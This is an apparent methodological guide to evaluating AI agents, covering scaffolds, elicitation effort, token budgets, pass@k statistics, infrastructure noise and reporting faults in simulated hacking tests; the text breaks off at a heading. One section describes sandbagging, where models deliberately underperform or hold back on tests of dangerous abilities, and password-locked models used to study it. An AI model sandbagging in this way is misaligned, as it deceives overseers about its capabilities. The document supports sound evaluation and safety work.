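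Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks for at least enough fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions and use tools properly. Developers now train their main models to do both, so evaluators mostly need fine-tuning for less finished models or to remove refusals. Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on one scaffold. In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model got worse in at least one scaffold that wasn't part of its training. Evaluators who fine-tune a model should therefore test it in more than one scaffold.

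### How much scaffolds change scores

Epoch AI thinks the choice of scaffold has a larger effect than any other choice an evaluator makes in setting up a benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. *Mingbird* (2026), which summarises the result, gives the largest difference for a single model as 28 points. The same change of scaffold can also help one model and hurt another. In the GAIA study's main regression, switching from the first scaffold to the third improved the reference model's results but worsened Claude Haiku's.

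Models may do best in the scaffold their own developer provides. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten long scenarios, such as building a game in stages. It compared the paper's own scaffold with toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI, and scored each agent by the percentage of criteria it met.

| Model | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
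| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude gained 20.5 points from its maker's toolkit, but GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 from its own maker's, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios. The evidence that models do better with their maker's toolkit therefore comes mainly from Claude. MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.6 also did best with Anthropic's toolkit, possibly because their developers had trained them to work with it.

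Two later studies found much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's own scaffold. Each model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Average scores varied more, and Kimi's was 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude Code. The scaffold mostly affected how consistently a model did well.

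In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. These percentages understate the scaffold's importance because so much of the variance in single runs comes from the tasks and from chance. If about half the runs succeed, 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation in success rate of about 3 percentage points between scaffolds, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. A 3-point difference is small but matters when two models have similar scores.

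The difference between these results may come from the scaffolds tested. A scaffold that lacks an essential tool, or has one the model can't use, can lower a model's score by tens of points. But each recent model seems to do about equally well across several mature coding scaffolds. An evaluator could therefore try two or three of those, including one from the model's maker, on the development tasks and spend the remaining time reading failed runs.

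Developers may still get slightly higher scores from their own models than others do. The survey of scaffold design lists a score of 77.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-source scaffold OpenHands, while Anthropic reported 80.9%. The survey attributes gaps of this size to choices such as prompts, extra computation and picking the best of several candidate answers.

### How much effort is right

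Evaluators disagree about how hard to work on a model before testing it. In safety testing, the usual argument is that they should work at least as hard as someone who wants to misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, or a reassuring result means little. They think this is feasible against amateurs but perhaps not against governments, whose abilities are secret. METR's guidelines add that once a model is widely available, many users will try many approaches, and one of them may find something the evaluators missed. The AI Security Institute varies the skill, knowledge and computing power available, to represent different kinds of attacker.

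A buyer, by contrast, wants to know a model's typical performance. The International Network says this still requires elicitation, but the result has to reflect how the model would perform in practice. A buyer's evaluator should repair a broken tool, since the real product presumably has a working one. Adding a custom debugging tool that no customer will have would overstate the performance the buyer will get.

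Treating models equally seems the fairest way to compare them, but equal treatment is hard to define. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes direct comparison difficult. But an identical scaffold may suit one model better than another. GPT-5.2 beats Claude 4.5 Opus by 6.6 points in AgencyBench's own scaffold, while Claude wins by 12.6 points when each model runs in its developer's toolkit. Evaluators could give every model the same number of rounds of scaffold development and let the scaffolds differ, although they may know one developer's models better than another's, which could favour those models.

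When the budget allows, the most informative option is to report two scores, one in a standard scaffold and one after a stated amount of elicitation. The difference shows how much the elicitation improved the score. At a minimum, readers need to know what the evaluator did. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless the scaffold is public. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies this to academic research on AI, which it says typically leaves out details about elicitation.

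### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to choose test setups that match both attackers and ordinary use. Signing is optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026.

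Appendix 3.2, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation when they assess severe, large-scale risks, to reduce the chance of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Suggested methods include scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and test-time compute. The elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could do. It must also match the model's expected use, for instance by providing equivalent scaffolds and tools.

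Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineers to fix bugs and refusals that could lower the score. They should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It doesn't define state-of-the-art elicitation in measurable terms, so two developers could do very different amounts of work and both claim to comply.

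The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported by late 2025 with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described some elicitation. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI mentioned scaffolding, prompting and special training, but not which tests used them. The Institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Outsiders can't tell whether those five did any elicitation without publishing it.

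Outside evaluators often get much less than 20 days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough to run a prepared test, but it leaves little time to find failures, repair the scaffold and test again.

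### When to stop

Under METR's guidelines, the development stage can end once the evaluator has addressed all the major types of failure, or the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. The evaluator must first fix every spurious failure or decide to correct for it in the final test. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this within a month. Its current time-horizon measurements typically take at least one to two weeks in total.

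The final test can show that the evaluator tuned the agent too little or too much. An agent that fails many easy tasks probably still has a spurious problem. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. METR recommends running a less tuned agent to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

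METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can later test that declaration by trying to beat the score. Even a careful search can't prove that no better scaffold exists, so Barnett and Thiergart treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability. If the agent still has failures that look easy to fix at the deadline, evaluators should say so in the report and give examples.

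### Deliberate underperformance

Most elicitation assumes the model is trying to succeed, but a model may do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might have trained it to fail particular tests, or the model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and hold back. Better tools won't help then, and the model may ignore an instruction to try its best. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning may find signs of sandbagging, but the model may not write down its intentions.

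Fine-tuning can help reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show. The evaluator trains the model on correct solutions to some tasks and then tests it on others. If a few solutions produce a very large improvement, the model probably had the ability already, since so few are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this idea in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and training on one hidden skill could also restore others. Rewarding the model for correct answers often worked without any demonstrations.

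In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the AI Security Institute, tested whether one team could identify which models another team had secretly trained to underperform. Prompting was unreliable, but training consistently brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration. Training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But the training was still useful for a safety official, who mainly needs to know what the model can do.

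This method is less reliable when evaluators can't produce good examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't demonstrate an attack that no one has discovered, or a skill that no person has. Training the model by rewarding success doesn't require demonstrations, but it does require a grader that can recognise success and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. For long tasks, a single demonstration may take an expert several days, and reward-based training may need thousands of long runs.

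Many outside evaluators can't fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues found that they often can only send it prompts and read its output, so they have to rely on the developer to do the training. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can follow METR's suggestion and first try their whole procedure on a password-locked model, which shows its full ability when given the password. They can then see how much of that ability their elicitation recovers without the password.

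## Setting the token budget and the number of attempts

A run that ends too early understates what a model can do, even with a good scaffold. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model had to build circuit simulations within a limit of 115,000 output tokens (the tokens the model itself writes). It passed 1 of 48 runs because it ran out of tokens before producing any work. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight.

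A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Two million tokens may be plenty for a job that takes a person ten minutes but run out early in one that takes two days. Scores on long tasks then partly reflect the budget, and so does the time horizon, which depends on those tasks.

### Two studies of larger budgets

Small token budgets used to have little effect on measured performance. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this no longer held for hacking tasks. AISI and the security firm Irregular tested older and newer models on their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used scaffolds that condensed earlier work so the agent could keep going.

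Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so raising it from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as raising it from 1 million to 2 million. Newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

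In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to seven benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold, and added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks. Each agent attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer.

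For every budget, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the share of runs that had produced a correct answer within it. Plotting that share against the budget gives the capability curve. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Some evaluators already allow more than 1 million tokens, so the team also measured the gain from raising the budget above the range that published tests typically use.

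| Benchmark | Typical maximum, in tokens | Tested maximum | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

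The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the software benchmarks, a generous existing budget captures most of the gain, but a budget of 1 million tokens misses a lot of it.

### How the budget changes a trend

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The Decoder reported that in a separate study by Lyptus Research, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

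Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so raising the budget makes the trend in horizons steeper. If every horizon grew by the same factor, the trend would stay the same. Suppose a larger budget doubles an old model's horizon from 30 minutes to 1 hour and raises a new model's from 2 hours to 14. The new model's lead grows from fourfold to fourteenfold, or from 2 doublings to 3.8, over the same period between release dates.

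For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on the study gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Few models set the frontier in a year, so these rates could change with the next release. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimated doubling time had already fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two newer models then exceeded both trends.

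McFadyen and colleagues found that, on most benchmarks, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't and succeeded more consistently. The newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but this effect was less uniform. A small budget therefore hides the newer models' gains on hard tasks, where they differ most from older ones.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. This is compatible with AISI's results if the levelling-off point moves to larger budgets with each generation. In that case, a budget that was ample for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

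### Why feedback seems to matter

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. For example, if an agent runs its code and sees an error, it can use another million tokens to fix it. An agent giving medical advice has nothing to run, so it may only reword an answer it can't improve.

The comparison of agents with and without feedback partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, submitting more answers raised scores by 25.2 points if the agent learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points if it didn't. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, where agents could run programs, feedback had no clear effect on whether they eventually succeeded. They could probably get much of the same information themselves.

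Missing feedback can't be the only reason the HealthBench curve was flat, because even when agents learned their score after every answer, going beyond 16,000 tokens added only about half a point. The models may have lacked medical knowledge, or the model judge's scores may have been too noisy to guide them. McFadyen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Planning a budget from human time

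An evaluator needs a starting budget before running anything. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed = tokens for a one-hour task × (human hours)^a

AISI estimates the exponent a at 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and 1.8 times as many if a is 0.85. If agents need 2 million tokens for a one-hour task and a is 0.85, a 20-hour task needs 2 million × 20^0.85, or about 26 million.

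| Human time | a = 0.7 | a = 0.85 | a = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 8 hours | 9 million | 12 million | 16 million |
| 20 hours | 16 million | 26 million | 40 million |
| 40 hours | 26 million | 46 million | 80 million |

The prediction of 26 million tokens is close to what AISI found on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

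These figures are a minimum, because AISI fitted the law to the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend, so a sensible cap is several times the prediction. AISI has allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. The law is uncertain for very long tasks. AISI says an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, but even if token use grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), a 40-hour week would need a billion tokens only if a one-hour task needed 25 million.

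The law also shows that something besides the budget limits agents. If every failure came from running out of tokens, a budget 20 times larger would make the horizon at least 20 times longer. AISI's estimate rose only 7 times, so many of the remaining failures probably come from a lack of ability.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that giving long tasks more tokens is mostly paying for more work, as an employer would pay a person for more hours, rather than making the test easier. Redwood recommends comparing the agent's cost with the human cost of the same task. In the example with an exponent of 0.85, the agent uses 2 million tokens per human hour on the one-hour task and only 1.3 million on the 20-hour task, so its cost relative to a human's is lower on the longer task.

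### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can give them all to one run or divide them among ten. One long run lets the agent build on earlier work and correct mistakes. Several short runs give it fresh starts, which help if it tends to commit early to a bad approach.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's full budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it.

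| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Short runs helped most on questions that need no working environment. On SWE-Bench Pro, dividing the budget into ten runs helped only when the total was above about 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million per run. Newer models gained less from dividing the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath.

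Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range. If a task usually takes between 8 million and 12 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million each will almost never solve it. For long tasks, evaluators should therefore give each run enough tokens to finish the task before adding more runs.

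### pass@k and pass^k

Once an agent has made several attempts at a task, the evaluator can summarise them in two opposite ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the evaluator has made n runs and c of them succeeded, the estimators are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Of all possible groups of k runs among the n recorded, the first formula counts those with at least one success, and the second counts those with only successes.

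In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. Of the 210 possible groups of four runs, only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@4 is 209/210, or 99.5%. Fifteen groups consist entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 15/210, or 7.1%.

A common shortcut is to treat the measured 60% as exact and calculate pass@4 as 1 − 0.4⁴, which is 97.4%, and pass^4 as 0.6⁴, which is 13.0%. On average, this underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k. The estimators above are correct on average if the runs are independent, but estimates from ten runs are still very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 31% to 83%, which corresponds to a pass^4 between about 1% and 48%.

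The evaluator has to calculate both measures for each task and then average each measure across tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt has the same average success rate, but its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%.

As with the coding model in the first section, a safety official wants pass@k, a buyer wants pass^k, and an analyst ranking models wants the plain success rate, which both measures equal when k = 1. But pass@k can overstate the danger if a failed attempt would alert the network's defenders.

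pass@k also overstates usefulness when nobody can tell which attempt is right, and an expert who can tell may not need the agent. A note on capability metrics from METR (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues on this problem. They found that without an automatic check, common ways of choosing among answers, such as taking a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

The same problem affects capability curves. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as correct if any of its answers was right, even when the agent had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. A buyer should therefore ask for a curve based on the final answer.

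Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors. If a grader passes 10% of wrong solutions at random, a model that never succeeds has a pass@4 of 34%.

### How many runs to make

Rare successes take the most runs to detect. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will all fail. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, so ten failures offer little reassurance about a dangerous ability.

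For easier tasks, most repeats add little information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that stops repeating a task once its estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In AISI's trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Those trials used benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, whose runs are short and cheap. An evaluator who can afford only five runs of a long task can save fewer runs.

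Short runs may be enough to compare models. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations apart using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, while their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict from short runs which new tasks a new model would solve, so an evaluator who wants to find the limit of a model's ability still needs long runs.

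### Testing for a plateau

A score is only a lower bound if the capability curve is still rising where the test stops. McFadyen and colleagues check this by measuring the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converting it to a gain per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

If an agent scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, g is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if g is below 1. By that test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. Raising the budget 37% above the typical level added an average of 1.3 points. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points.

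The test is sensitive to luck. A g of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, which, with 100 tasks and five runs each, is one or two late successes out of 500 runs. The verdict can easily change, as it did for The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, according to AISI, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues, who measured the average number of steps completed over five runs, classed Mythos Preview as having levelled off.

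A flat curve can also mean that agents stopped trying. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% ran out of tokens. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, describes a similar problem on PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Several agents stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. The evaluator should count how many runs ended at the cap, how many the agent ended itself and how many crashed. If agents often give up early, the evaluator should look at the scaffold before changing the budget.

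A model that reaches its token limit won't necessarily score higher with a larger one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly reached its limit, but raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved its score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

That exercise also drew curves from finished runs, by counting a success at a given budget only if the run had used no more tokens than that. This method needs fewer runs because one set of long runs covers every smaller budget. But METR points out that an agent may work differently if it expects to have a day rather than a week, so a long run cut short isn't quite the same as a short run. METR recommends telling agents their budget, and says it is unclear how large the effect is. In one test in the circuit study, the researchers told agents that the limit was 115,000 tokens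 but allowed 230,000, and all four runs passed. The real limit mattered more than the stated one in that test, though four runs is a very small sample.

The surest way to check whether a low score reflects a small budget rather than a lack of ability is to run the tasks again with a much larger budget. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. When it reran Kimi K3 with 180 minutes instead of 45, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, because it could try its drafts on the other model and adjust them.

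### Limits in tokens, money or time

A token limit doesn't depend on prices or on how fast a company's servers are, but evaluators count tokens differently. Each time an agent acts, the model usually receives the whole record of its work again. In one successful run in the circuit study, the agent made 153 requests, and the input per request grew to 164,000 tokens. If the input grew steadily, the model received about 12.5 million tokens but wrote only about 50,000. An evaluator who reports "a budget of 1 million tokens" therefore has to say whether that includes the tokens the model receives or only those it writes.

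*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens by their approximate cost. Output tokens count double, and repeated input that the system has stored counts one-tenth. By that rule, the same run would count as a little under 2 million tokens. Agents in that study also had a ten-hour limit and could check how many tokens and how much time they had left.

A dollar limit suits a buyer, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested models on controlling robots. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the three Claude models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $18.90 for Opus 5 and $11.20 for Fable 5.1, because it took more turns and failed more often. Prices change, so an evaluator who sets a dollar limit should also record the tokens used. The limit should include other expenses too, such as the computers an agent uses for experiments.

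Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed, or so large that agents with no chance of succeeding keep running. The budget that minimizes it suits a buyer but can be too small for a safety test. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs at an average cost of $4, and in 48% at $8 with a larger budget. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $17, but a test with the smaller budget misses tasks that a determined attacker could afford to complete. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford the larger budget.

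Another option is to let the agent spend as much as it would cost to pay a person to do the task. According to a post on benchmark budgets by METR staff, agents spend at most a few dollars on each WeirdML task, although a person would probably need several hours.

A time limit is appropriate when the user has a deadline, but the limit can change how models rank. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes, while Anthropic's Fable had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished ahead, 67.1% to 63.1%, but cost more than twice as much per task.

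Time limits can also make one scaffold look better than another. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended Terminal-Bench's time limits up to 32-fold. At the standard limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a scaffold from the makers of Terminal-Bench. With more time, most of that gap disappeared.

Server speed also affects how long a run takes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) corrects for this by calculating the model's time at a fixed 100 tokens per second and adding the time the agent's computer took. An evaluator comparing models can set the main limit in tokens, keep a generous time limit to stop runs that hang, and record the cost and duration of every run. Readers can then redraw the curve against whichever limit applies to them.

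## Running the test and checking the transcripts

Once the tasks, grader, scaffold and budget are ready, the evaluator has to carry out hundreds of long runs, and some will fail for reasons unrelated to the model. METR launches six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. METR says these should take about a day in theory, but it often has to restart runs because machines break down or tasks need repairs.

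A short trial on the final machines and settings can catch many of these problems. It should include some of the longest tasks and those that need the most memory. The evaluator should also check that a known solution to each task passes there, since a task that worked on the designer's computer may not work on the test machines. Before the full test, the evaluator should write down which errors justify a restart and who will review suspicious runs, because someone who makes these rules after seeing the scores may favour the result they expected.

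Even a sensible restart rule can bias the score. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, taking 10 hours when it succeeds and 40 when it fails, and the machines crash at random about once every 50 hours. About 82% of the successful runs would finish without a crash, but only 45% of the failed runs would. If the evaluator restarts every crashed run from the beginning until it finishes, about 65% of the finished runs would be successes. Resuming from a saved copy of the agent's work avoids this bias. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report how many runs crashed and how long each had run before crashing.

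### Memory limits

Anthropic wrote *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after finding that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed from those on the official leaderboard and that machine errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

Each task in the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The software that runs the tasks has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a task and the limit at which it stops the task. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's system let tasks exceed that amount temporarily.

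Anthropic then tried six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Machine errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | — |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

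Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, machine errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes could explain less than half of that rise, even if every rescued run had passed. The rest came from agents using methods that only work with plenty of memory.

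In one statistical task, for example, some models first install a large collection of data-science software. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models code the necessary mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Three times the recommended amount won't suit every benchmark. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising memory fivefold increased the score by only 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends publishing the reserved amount and the hard limit for every task, and choosing them so that scores at the two differ by no more than chance. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators used matching set-ups. The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic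 models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other developers.

Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy. They didn't measure this effect. An evaluator comparing two models can alternate their runs so that both run at busy and quiet times.

### The company serving the model

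Evaluators usually reach a model over the internet, and several companies may host the same open model. Epoch AI tested open models through different hosts on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, averaging four runs for each, and found that every model's score varied with the host. When a question produced an error, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and counted it as wrong if the retries also failed.

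Some hosts limited the number of requests, and others allowed shorter answers than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens to answer these questions properly, which some hosts didn't allow. Epoch AI also used an intermediary called OpenRouter to reach Amazon's hosting service, and the setting for how much the model should reason didn't get through. No error message appeared, and the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings.

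Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain in its published scores, so the differences in this experiment are larger than a careful evaluator would get. But retrying failed requests doesn't help if the host has shortened an answer or ignored a setting without reporting an error. Hosts also had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test models as soon as they come out.

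Rare errors matter more on long tasks because the agent makes many requests. If one request in 1,000 fails and is not retried, about 39% of runs that need 500 requests will have at least one failure. The scaffold should retry failed requests and record each failure.

Evaluators can use the model developer's own service as a reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often protects data less well than other hosts. Evaluators with private tasks can first run a public benchmark on both the developer's service and a host with better data protection. If the scores match, they can run the private tasks on that host.

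### Reporting a result affected by a fault

Evaluators sometimes have to report a result from a test with a known fault. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Both models in the title took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The agents were supposed to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's explanation that a mistake in a router's settings let the agent pose as a machine inside the network. The agent could then reach protected services directly and skip a stage of the attack.

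The agents still had to defeat the protected services themselves, and if the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same head start, that wasn't enough for it to succeed. The test supports the claim that the newer models can take over a small, hardened network once they can reach its internal services, but it doesn't show whether they could have reached those services from outside.

AISI disclosed the fault along with other conditions that made the attack easier. The developer's safeguards were off, no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on simulated machines. AISI also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

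The most reliable remedy is to fix the fault and rerun the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 more runs would cost about $2,000. The evaluator would also have to retest the older model, because otherwise the comparison would be between one model tested on the faulty network and another tested on the repaired one.

The phrase "every completed run" leaves out runs that were interrupted. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving out an interrupted run is fair if the agent didn't cause the interruption. An agent attacking a network might well crash it, so the evaluator should check the cause and report both the number of runs started and the number completed.

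### Reading the transcripts

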